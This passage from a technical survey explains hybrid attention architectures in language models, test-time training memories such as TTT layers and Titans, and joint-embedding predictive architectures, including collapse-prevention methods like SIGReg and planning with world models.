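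Bae and colleagues found a smaller difference. With equal training compute, their sliding-window hybrid reached a loss of 2.724 and the alternating Mamba hybrid reached 2.716. The sliding-window hybrid used a much wider window of 512 tokens, plus 64 tokens from the start of the input. It did worse than the Mamba hybrid at summarising government reports, but slightly better on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. At this scale, keeping some full attention affects quality more than choosing between windows and recurrent layers.

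### MiniMax's two reversals

MiniMax-01, from January 2025, was one of the largest early hybrids, with more than 400 billion parameters and six or seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. MiniMax then gave up the hybrid approach and used full attention in every layer of M2, which it released in October 2025.

MiniMax said that its earlier hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but, at larger scale, were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. It also described practical problems. Memory traffic limited the speed of linear-attention layers even in training, and the recurrent state was sensitive to low-precision storage. Serving software lacked good support for reusing the processed start of a prompt and for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

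This is a serious reason not to judge hybrids by benchmark averages, but it may not apply to all of them. MiniMax-01 used Lightning attention. Wang and colleagues note that this has the same fixed decay as RetNet, the design that had almost no recall in their hybrids. MiniMax-01's ratio of linear to full attention was also at or above the top of the range they recommend. Newer hybrids have more full attention, and their linear layers can correct what they have stored.

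The software has also improved. Moonshot has contributed code that lets vLLM, a widely used serving program, reuse the processed start of a prompt across requests to models with KDA. The company says such reuse covers more than 90 per cent of the input tokens in its coding workloads.

When MiniMax next made long inputs more efficient to process, in its 2026 model M3, it used sparse attention in nearly every layer instead of returning to linear attention. Sparse attention does not compress earlier tokens into a recurrent state.

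### Layer ratios in released models

Other developers have kept linear layers, and several have settled on nearly the same ratio:

| Model | Developer | Layers with a fixed-size memory | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H, 1B and 7B | IBM | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 full | 9:1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 full | 3:1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 36 linear | 12 sparse | 3:1 |
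| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 KDA | 24 gated MLA | 2.9:1 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | Yandex | 36 KDA | 12 full | 3:1 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines both kinds of saving. Liu and colleagues also call GLM-5.3 a hybrid, but in a different sense, because it uses sparse attention and none of its layers has a fixed-size memory.

Kimi K3 is by far the largest of these models, with 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active for each token. According to SGLang, the model's 24 MLA layers need about 27 GB of cache on each processor for a million tokens. Its recurrent states add only about 0.05 GB. With MLA in all 93 layers, the model would need about 105 GB.

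Moonshot claims a further benefit in training. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company says that K3 has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. The figure covers several changes at once:

- KDA in most layers
- Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers
- a mixture-of-experts design that sends each token to 16 of 896 experts
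- revised training methods and data

The announcement doesn't divide the gain among them, so 2.5 doesn't measure the effect of linear attention alone. In Yandex's experiments, which tested two of the items, Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 and KDA lowered it by 0.02. The comparison with K3 is rough because KDA replaced Gated DeltaNet in that test, whereas K2 had full attention, and Yandex's models were hundreds of times smaller than K3.

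Moonshot's benchmark results show that a hybrid can work at very large scale, but not that it is the best design at that scale, since the company has not published a full-attention version of K3. Moonshot itself reports that K3 performs somewhat worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers have not disclosed their architectures.

### How common hybrids have become

Tan and colleagues listed 59 releases from 14 families of language models, up to 22 September 2026. Hybrids made up 9 of the 25 releases they could classify from 2024 and 2025 (36 per cent), and 17 of the 27 from 2026 (63 per cent).

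This increase overstates the spread of linear attention, because the category includes models that mix sliding windows with full attention. The inventory also covers only selected notable models and doesn't weight them by use. Closed laboratories rarely disclose how their models store context, so the counts mainly describe open-weight models. Tan and colleagues marked releases with too little information as undisclosed.

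They also examined eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026, all of which kept some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens, through full attention or a sparse selection. The model Yandex described in November does too. Developers are thus now willing to remove full attention from most layers, but the strongest open models still don't rely on fixed-size memory alone.

### Converting a trained Transformer

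Developers can convert a trained Transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. They keep some of its attention layers and replace the others with linear or state-space layers. The feed-forward layers can stay unchanged. A new layer can start from the matrices of the attention layer it replaces, because linear attention and Mamba-2 also use queries, keys and values.

The converted model still performs poorly at first because the old matrices were trained to work with a softmax. Distillation corrects this by training the converted model to give probabilities similar to those the original model assigns to every possible next token in a text. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, which contains only the token that actually came next.

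Wang, Paliotta and colleagues applied this method to Llama models in *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024). A hybrid that kept a quarter of the attention layers performed about as well as the original on chat benchmarks. The whole process took less than five days on eight processors for a version that kept half of them. Zebra-Llama (2025) needed 7 to 11 billion training tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. Its models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters kept 97 to 100 per cent of the original models' average score on general tests, with a cache less than 4 per cent of the original size.

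General tests are a weak check on conversion, though, because they mostly use short inputs. The KDA models of Siems and colleagues had similar average scores on these tests with and without full attention, despite a large gap in recall. A converted model could likewise lose much of its recall without a visible drop in its average. The experiments of Zeng and colleagues suggest another risk, since the layers just before an attention layer may prepare its query. Developers therefore need to test which layers they can replace, and some already do so by measuring how much the output changes when they replace each one.

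Conversion mainly reduces the cost of running a model. Someone still has to pay to pretrain the original Transformer, and that pretraining supplies nearly all of the converted model's knowledge. But a laboratory that already has a strong full-attention model can use conversion to try a hybrid cheaply before committing a full training run to one.

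## Memory that is trained while the model runs

The recurrent layers in today's hybrids store information about earlier tokens in a matrix, a table of numbers that they update with a fixed formula. In test-time training, the memory is a small machine-learning model. Each token or chunk of tokens changes the model's weights by a step of gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the whole network. The memory still has a fixed size, but it can represent more complicated relations between keys and values than a matrix can.

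### Writing by gradient descent

Sun, Li and colleagues developed test-time training (TTT) layers in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Like attention, the layer computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ for each token. Its memory is a function $f$ with weights $W$, which should return the value when given the key. The layer measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

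$$\ell_t(W) = \left\|f(k_t; W) - v_t\right\|^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The layer reads the memory by computing $f(q_t; W_t)$. The loss is self-supervised, meaning its target comes from the input itself rather than from human labels.

Training therefore happens in two nested loops. The inner loop updates $W$ while the model processes its input. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets everything else, including the memory's initial weights and the matrices that produce the keys and values. Because these affect the inner updates, the outer loop has to differentiate through those updates, which means computing gradients of gradients.

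The delta rule is a special case. If the memory is a matrix $S$, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is $\beta_t$, then

$$\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|S_{t-1}k_t - v_t\right\|^2 = (S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Plain linear attention also fits this scheme. It results when the layer computes every gradient at the empty starting memory, where the error is always the full value.

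A deeper memory can store relations that no matrix can. A linear memory that returns 1 for the key 1 must return −1 for the key −1, whatever its update rule. A two-layer network can return 1 for both by adding $\max(0, k)$ and $\max(0, -k)$. A deeper memory also has more weights in which to store information. The one used by Sun and colleagues has a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, so with an input width of 128 it has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16,384 in a 128 × 128 matrix.

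Sun and colleagues trained TTT models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with a Transformer and Mamba. On books, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while the Transformer's and both TTT models' kept improving up to 32,000. At equal training compute, the TTT model with a two-layer memory did worse than the one with a linear memory on short contexts and better on long ones.

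The main difficulty is speed. Each gradient depends on the weights from the previous step, and with a nonlinear memory the hardware can't combine steps in a parallel scan. Sun and colleagues therefore compute the gradients for 16 tokens at once, using the weights from the start of the batch. A million tokens still take 62,500 updates in sequence. Larger batches would run faster but make the memory less accurate. In a model with 125 million parameters, going from one batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. The two-layer memory was still slow for the amount of arithmetic it needs, and Sun and colleagues left open whether its benefits would outweigh the slowness.

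### Titans

Titans, from Google Research, adds momentum and forgetting to the gradient step. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. In the notation used above, the update is

$$P_t = \mu_t\,P_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = \alpha_t\,W_{t-1} + P_t$$

The layer computes all three coefficients from the current token. The factor $\alpha_t$ works like the decay gate in linear attention, and $\mu_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over. With $\mu$ fixed at 0.9 and no forgetting, a single write eventually grows to ten times its initial size. Behrouz and colleagues justify momentum by pointing out that what follows a surprising event may also be worth remembering. But momentum by itself only repeats the earlier write and gives no extra weight to the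 tokens that follow.

The memory can work alone or together with attention. In the variant that did best on long inputs, the model cuts the input into segments, uses each segment to query the memory, and places the results in front of the segment. It then applies ordinary attention to both.

The largest model had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. The best Titans variants averaged 52.5 per cent on general language tests, compared with 48.6 for a Transformer and 51.4 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention. The differences were much larger on long-context tests. On one needle-in-a-haystack test with 16,000 tokens, Titans scored 95 per cent, while Mamba-2, DeltaNet and the earlier TTT layers scored zero. That comparison did not include a full-attention model.

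Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans works on inputs of more than two million tokens and outperforms GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long documents. In one version of the test, they fine-tuned Titans on the tasks. They mention fine-tuning only for the small models, so GPT-4 was probably at a disadvantage. Titans also led in a version without fine-tuning.

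In ablation tests, replacing the deep memory with a linear one lowered accuracy on long inputs from 92.7 to 85.3 per cent, and removing the forgetting mechanism lowered it to 85.6. Training speed did not fall as sequences got longer. But the memory was slightly slower to train than Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, and each additional memory layer slowed it further.

There is less independent evidence. Google had released no code and its description of Titans left several choices open, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited* (2025). The memory improved results in their tests. In film recommendation, for example, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established Transformer model scored 0.45. Titans and a similar Transformer were about equally good at predicting missing words. These experiments used sequences of at most 512 tokens, often cut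 into chunks of 32, so they don't test the claims about very long inputs.

### Training the whole model on its context

In a TTT layer, the memory learns to match keys with values, which is only indirectly useful for predicting text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, instead train the model on its context with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They start from a Transformer whose attention covers a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. The procedure is as follows:

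1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. It computes the average loss and takes one gradient step, which changes only the feed-forward parts in the last quarter of its layers.
3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. In decoding, it takes a step whenever it has generated another 1,000 tokens.

Each of the layers that change also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

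Researchers had already trained language models on their input, a method called dynamic evaluation. But ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, and such weights don't necessarily improve quickly when updated. Tandon and colleagues therefore run the updates during pretraining too, and optimize the starting weights for low loss with those updates. In a toy model without attention, the updates helped only slightly after ordinary pretraining, but they brought performance close to that of full attention when the starting weights had been trained for them.

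The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. The six baselines were full attention, sliding windows alone, a hybrid with one full-attention layer for every five sliding-window layers, and sliding windows combined with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or TTT layers that match keys with values. At every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end method had a slightly lower loss than full attention. The other methods did worse by comparison as the context grew.

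Most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens and was already present in the first 1,000, before the model had updated its weights, so the lower loss is not evidence of a better memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. The comparison with a model that uses sliding windows alone is better evidence that the updates carry useful information, because that model has nearly the same architecture but had the highest loss of all at 128,000 tokens.

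The updates did not preserve exact details. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter models found a number hidden in a long text. The last row is the share of the text that fits in the window.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Hybrid with some full attention | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 29% |
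| Sliding window only | 100% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| Gated DeltaNet with sliding window | 100% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 5% |
| Key–value TTT with sliding window | 100% | 43% | 27% | 16% | 5% |
| End-to-end TTT | 99% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| Share of text in the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The last four methods scored about as well as a model that could find the number only when it was still inside the window, so their long-term memories apparently added nothing. A gradient step on next-token loss stores what helps predict the text that follows, and a random number in the middle of a novel doesn't help with that.

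These results are another reason to test Titans independently at this scale. Tandon and colleagues say Titans is built similarly to their key–value baseline, which found the number in 43 per cent of the texts with 16,000 tokens. Titans scored over 96 per cent at the same length on a similar test. The two models are not identical, so the difference could come from the update rule, the training or how each test was set up.

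### Speed and the cost of training

On an H100 processor, the end-to-end method processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention. It needs only 128 updates for such a prompt, and each uses large matrix multiplications that suit the hardware.

It also uses a large memory. In a model with 760 million parameters, the weights that change hold 88 million numbers, not far below the 108.5 million in all the recurrent states of Kimi K3, a model more than 3,000 times larger. When Tandon and colleagues shrank this memory by updating only three of the model's 24 layers instead of six, the model no longer kept pace with full attention as the context grew. In a service with many users, however, every active session would need its own copy of the 88 million weights, about 176 MB at two bytes each.

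Training is the larger obstacle. It took 3.4 times as long as training with full attention on sequences of 8,000 tokens. It was 1.2 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but developers usually do most of their pretraining on short sequences. Much of the delay comes from computing gradients of gradients, which the standard FlashAttention software does not support. Tandon and colleagues propose either writing new software or starting from a trained Transformer, which would limit the slower procedure to a small part of training. They had not yet tried either.

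The paper predicts that the method will keep up with full attention in much larger training runs. In its experiments, the method's advantage over full attention shrank at first as training compute increased, then changed little beyond about 760 million parameters or 48 billion training tokens. The evidence for this leveling off comes from only a few model sizes.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In a Transformer, attention takes in new information at every token, while the feed-forward layers don't change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a range of update rates between these extremes, using a chain of feed-forward blocks called a continuum memory system. One block might take a gradient step every 500 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every million. Each step uses the gradients accumulated since the block's last update.

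Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow blocks keep knowledge longer. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, the slower blocks also learn the starting weights of the faster ones, so lost knowledge can be recovered. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues argue that the updates need little extra computation, because only a few blocks update at any time and the hardware can process all tokens between two updates in parallel.

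Their model Hope combines this memory with a sequence layer, developed from Titans, that learns its own update rule. A variant keeps a Transformer's attention and replaces only its feed-forward parts. The tests cover language modelling, needle retrieval, BABILong, learning a new language, answering questions about a new collection of texts, and learning new categories one group at a time. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues present Hope as a proof of concept and call the results promising.

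### Memory for one input and learning that lasts

A model that handles a long context remembers what it has read until the input ends. Continual learning means a model keeps new knowledge or skills for later, unrelated uses without losing old ones. Changing weights during use can serve either purpose, and the term "test-time training" covers both.

TTT layers, Titans and the end-to-end method have so far shown that they can use a long context. *Nested Learning* points out that what such a memory learns disappears with the context. For this reason, *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test-time memorization" for its related memory, which learns from a window of tokens at each step. If a user corrects such a model's mistake on Monday, the model starts a new session on Tuesday from its original weights and may repeat the mistake. Tandon and colleagues describe long context as a continual-learning problem,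 but their experiments measure only prediction and recall within one sequence.

A developer could save the changed weights, but later updates can overwrite earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To test for continual learning, researchers therefore have to teach a model one thing, then others, and then check whether it has retained the first.

In an experiment closer to lasting learning, Di Nepi and colleagues froze all of their Titans model except its memory, which they trained for 50 passes over news articles. Performance barely changed, and further training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen layers could not adapt to the new contents of the memory. Before this training, the model predicted only about one in 18 missing words correctly, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

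Of these designs, only Hope comes with tests aimed at continual learning. Its results on new languages, texts and categories are relevant to whether a model can add knowledge over time, while its needle-in-a-haystack and BABILong results concern long context. The continual-learning tests are much narrower than months of varied use, in which a model would have to select what to keep without guidance.

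## How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) changes what a model predicts, whereas the memories described so far change how it stores its context. A JEPA predicts embeddings, so it never has to produce the missing pixels or words.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need enormous numbers of trials. He suggested that people and animals have world models, which they learn largely by observation and use to predict how a situation will develop and what their actions would change. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't report experiments.

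### Why predict an embedding

In LeCun's main example, a model predicts later frames of a video. Some details, such as leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond, are practically unpredictable. Suppose a moving leaf makes a pixel either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best forecast under squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and the error is 0.25 every time. If leaves fill half of a 224 × 224 frame, which has about 50,000 pixels, they add about 6,300 to the total error however long the model trains. Predicting a car in the wrong place might add only a few hundred, although the car's position matters far more to a driver.

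In a JEPA, the target is the output of an encoder, which can leave out the leaves. One encoder turns the visible part $x$ into an embedding $s_x$, another turns the missing part $y$ into $s_y$, and a predictor estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$. With squared distance, the error is

$$E = \left\|s_y - \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\right\|^2$$

If $s_y$ contains the car's position and speed but not the leaves, the predictor can get it right. The drawback is that the model's predictions are hard to display. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the aim as determining which representations fit the observations, rather than what the world will look like.

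Leaving out detail doesn't help when the uncertain part matters to the prediction. Suppose a car approaching a fork is equally likely to go left or right, and the embedding of the later frame contains −1 for left and 1 for right. A predictor trained with squared error would output 0, which corresponds to neither road. LeCun's formula therefore includes a latent variable $z$ for information that the visible part doesn't supply, so one value of $z$ gives the left branch and another gives the right.

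The variable $z$ must carry little information. If it had as many numbers as $s_y$, the predictor could ignore $x$ and output $z$, so some value of $z$ would always give zero error.

### Can generative models learn the same abstractions?

Generative models, which predict the input itself, can learn useful abstractions too. Recognising that a picture shows a dog helps a network fill in the hidden half of the dog's face. The network's inner layers can represent that it is a dog even if the fur in the output is blurred.

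The masked autoencoder (MAE), for example, reconstructs hidden pixels. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) compared it with I-JEPA, their JEPA for images, in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*. They froze encoders of the same size and trained only a linear classifier on the embeddings. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, MAE reached 77.2 per cent and I-JEPA 79.3 per cent. On a test of identifying species, MAE scored 32.9 per cent and I-JEPA 47.6 per cent. I-JEPA also needed less than a tenth of the training compute. Predicting pixels still produced abstractions, but less efficiently.

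More abstract targets aren't always better, though. Assran and colleagues note that when researchers fine-tuned the whole network, pixel prediction had outperformed BEiT, which predicts codes from a separate, fixed encoder.

Generative models can also allow for more than one outcome. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so unpredictable wording adds to its loss without forcing it to output an average. Assigning probabilities is harder for images, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible frames. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call probabilistic models intractable in continuous, high-dimensional spaces. Many video generators avoid this problem by learning to draw plausible samples without calculating exact probabilities. LeCun still objects that generative models are wasteful, because they can move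 unpredictable detail into a latent variable but can't drop it altogether, whereas an encoder can.

JEPA training favours embeddings that are easy to predict, so the model may drop details that matter but are hard to predict, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road. LeCun suggests training extra outputs on variables that matter for the task so that the embedding has to keep them, but someone has to choose those variables in advance.

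### I-JEPA step by step

I-JEPA consists of a context encoder, a target encoder and a predictor. All three are Vision Transformers, which treat square patches of an image as tokens. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image has 256 patches. Training handles each image as follows:

1. The target encoder processes the whole image and produces an embedding for every patch.
2. The program picks four rectangular target blocks at random. Each covers 15 to 20 per cent of the image, or about 38 to 51 patches.
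3. It picks a context block that covers 85 to 100 per cent of the image, then removes every patch that is also in a target block.
4. The context encoder processes only the remaining patches.
5. For each target block, the predictor receives the context encoder's output and a marker for the position of each hidden patch. It predicts the embeddings of those patches.

The loss is the squared distance between predicted and target embeddings, summed over the patches in each block $B_i$ and averaged over the $M = 4$ blocks:

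$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i}\left\|\hat{s}^{(i)}_j - s_j\right\|^2$$

Assran and colleagues say it is crucial that the target encoder processes the whole image before the program selects the blocks. The embedding of a patch on a dog's ear can then reflect that the ear belongs to a dog. The blocks also have to be large, probably because a network could fill in a small one by continuing the texture around it.

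I-JEPA has no latent variable for unknown outcomes. The only extra information its predictor receives is the positions of the hidden patches, so it makes one prediction for each patch in a block.

### How zero loss can mean total failure

In complete representation collapse, the encoders produce the same embedding for every input. Suppose both encoders output (1, 1) for every patch of every image. The predictor can then achieve zero loss by always outputting (1, 1), even though the embeddings contain no information about the images.

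Training can drift toward collapse gradually. Multiplying all the embeddings and predictions by 0.1 cuts the squared error by a factor of 100 without improving the predictions. In a partial form, called dimensional collapse, the embeddings still vary, but only in a few directions. For example, every number in an embedding might be a copy of the first.

A JEPA's encoder produces the target, so training can lower the error by making the target easier to predict. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because the text fixes the target.

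Contrastive methods prevent collapse by pushing the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart. LeCun argues against them because the number of comparisons they need may grow exponentially with the length of the embedding.

### Slow targets and statistical penalties

I-JEPA prevents collapse by treating its two encoders differently. Gradient descent updates only the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder has the same structure as the context encoder, and its weights $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

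$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.99$, the target encoder's weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the context encoder's weights at each step. Because the gradient stops at the target, training can't reduce the error directly by moving the target towards the prediction. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) gives this kind of asymmetry a central role in preventing collapse.

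Two constant encoders would still have zero loss, so the method makes training less likely to end in this collapsed solution but does not eliminate it. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) describes such training as brittle because developers have to tune several settings together.

VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, penalises collapse directly. It calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each embedding component over a batch of inputs, and the covariance $C_{kl}$ of each pair of components. It then adds this penalty to the prediction error:

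$$\mu\sum_k \max(0,\ \gamma - \sigma_k) + \nu\sum_{k \ne l} C_{kl}^2$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\nu$ set the strength of the two terms, and $\gamma$ is the smallest spread that incurs no variance penalty. A constant encoder has $\sigma_k = 0$ for every $k$, so it incurs the largest possible variance penalty. An encoder that copies one varying number into every component avoids the variance penalty but incurs the covariance penalty.

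Some degenerate embeddings still pass both tests. Suppose the first component $u$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the second is either $u$ or $-u$ with equal probability. Both components have a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is zero. Yet all the points lie on two crossed lines, so most of the plane is empty.

### SIGReg: testing random directions

LeJEPA replaces these penalties with Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Comparing two distributions directly is difficult when the embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects every embedding in the batch onto random directions and checks whether the resulting numbers along each direction look like a standard Gaussian. If the projections onto every possible direction are standard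 Gaussian, the full distribution is an isotropic Gaussian.

The X-shaped cloud is not Gaussian when projected onto the diagonal, because half of the projected points lie at exactly zero. An embedding $(u, u)$ projects to $\sqrt2\,u$, and $(u, -u)$ projects to 0.

For each direction $a$, Balestriero and LeCun recommend the Epps–Pulley test. With $N$ embeddings $s_n$ in the batch, it calculates

$$T(a) = N\int\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,\mathrm{i}\,t\,(a\cdot s_n)} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

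The first term averages waves of frequency $t$ over the projected points, and the second is the average a standard Gaussian would give. The weight $w(t)$ reduces the influence of high frequencies. At $t = 2$, a Gaussian gives 0.14, the X gives 0.51 along its diagonal, and a cloud collapsed to zero gives 1. Unlike a test based on high powers of the embeddings, this one has bounded gradients, which helps keep training stable.

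The program averages the result over the directions and draws new ones at every step. In an experiment with 512 dimensions, of which only two had the X shape, 16 fresh directions per step were enough to find the X and spread it out. The complete loss has a single trade-off setting:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$$

Balestriero and LeCun recommend $\lambda = 0.05$. In their image experiments, the program takes several crops from each image, and the prediction loss pulls every crop's embedding towards the average embedding of the large crops. This version needs no target encoder, stopped gradient or predictor. They think a predictor is justified only when the two views contain different information, for example when an action happens between them.

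LeJEPA also makes the training loss more informative. A scaling law needs a loss that tracks performance, but in other recent JEPAs the loss is a poor guide to how useful the embeddings will be. Dawid and LeCun warn that models of this kind measure error in arbitrary units, so the errors of two separately trained models are not directly comparable. SIGReg fixes the scale of the embeddings, and in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments the rank correlation between training loss and classification accuracy was about 85 per cent.

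### Is a Gaussian the right target?

Balestriero and LeCun proved that an isotropic Gaussian minimises certain measures of error when nothing is known about the tasks that will use the embeddings. For a linear classifier or regression, the benefit comes from spreading the variance evenly across the embedding's components. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated components with a total variance of 2. The total variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the two component variances. That sum is 2 if the variance is split evenly, and about 10.5 if it is split into 1.9 and 0.1.

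The argument is weaker if most useful tasks depend on the same few components. In the uneven example, a task that uses only the first component has a smaller error than it would with an even split.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't reach an isotropic Gaussian in practice. In such a Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but pulling related views together makes the two dependent. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls the distributions of length and direction separately and lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs (passes through the training data). SIGReg can evidently prevent collapse without reaching its target, so its success doesn't show that a Gaussian is the best target.

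### Planning with actions

To plan, a model has to predict what an action would change. Developers train it on recordings of observations and actions, and the predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action $a_t$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter model of this kind from raw pixels, using SIGReg to prevent collapse.

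The model can then plan towards a goal given as an image. It encodes the current image and the goal image, and feeds a proposed sequence of actions through the predictor one step at a time. The planner looks for the sequence whose predicted end lies nearest to the goal's embedding $s_{\text{goal}}$:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\left\|\hat{s}_T - s_{\text{goal}}\right\|^2$$

For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, the current state is 2, the goal is 5, and each action adds −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 possible three-step sequences, and only +1, +1, +1 reaches the goal. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) analyses the one-step case, where the planner compares the predicted results of single actions.

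Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical, since five possible actions over ten steps give almost 10 million sequences. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the planner can compute the gradient of the distance back through the predictor and use it to adjust the whole sequence. Prediction errors can accumulate because each step starts from the previous prediction. LeCun therefore proposes that the system carry out only the first action or first few actions, then observe the result and plan again, as in conventional model-predictive control.

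LeCun also proposed stacking JEPAs for longer plans. A higher level would predict further ahead in less detail, and its plan would set subgoals for the level below. In a plan for commuting to work, the higher level might set the subgoal of reaching the station, and lower levels would plan the steps for leaving the house and driving there.

Planning by distance works only if distances between embeddings are meaningful. After a complete collapse, all embeddings would be identical, so every plan would appear to reach the goal. Embeddings can also contain all the relevant information but distort the distances between states, so that the predicted state nearest the goal is not the best one.

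### When the embedding recovers the state of the world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved conditions under which LeJEPA's embeddings preserve these distances. They assume that a scene depends on a set of hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that an unknown process turns these into an image. The theorem requires the following:

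- The variables are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution.
- Between two views of the scene, each variable changes to $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$. Here $\eta$ is new Gaussian noise, and $\rho$, the correlation between the views, is the same for every variable and lies between 0 and 1.
- The embedding has exactly as many numbers as the scene has hidden variables.
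- Training reaches the best possible agreement between views, with embeddings that exactly follow the target Gaussian.

The embedding must then equal $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A single number in the embedding may mix two joint angles, but a linear map can separate them, and the embedding preserves all distances.

The proof relies on nonlinear functions of $z$ being less correlated between views than linear ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. If half of a feature's variance is linear and half quadratic, the correlation is 0.855. Any nonlinear component therefore lowers the correlation that training is designed to maximise.

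Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. But the proof requires only that the embeddings have equal variances and no covariance, which VICReg is also designed to produce, so it is not an argument for SIGReg over simpler penalties. In synthetic tests with up to 2,048 hidden variables, both methods recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the variance.

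Real training meets the conditions only approximately. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the agreement loss over its minimum, and $\varepsilon$ the deviation of the embeddings' covariance from its target. In a Gaussian world, the expected squared error of the recovered variables is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

For two hidden variables with a total variance of 2, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 when $\rho = 0.9$. When $\rho = 0.99$, the bound rises to 1.93, which is so close to the total variance that it guarantees almost nothing. Nearly identical views therefore provide a weak training signal unless the optimisation is extremely precise.

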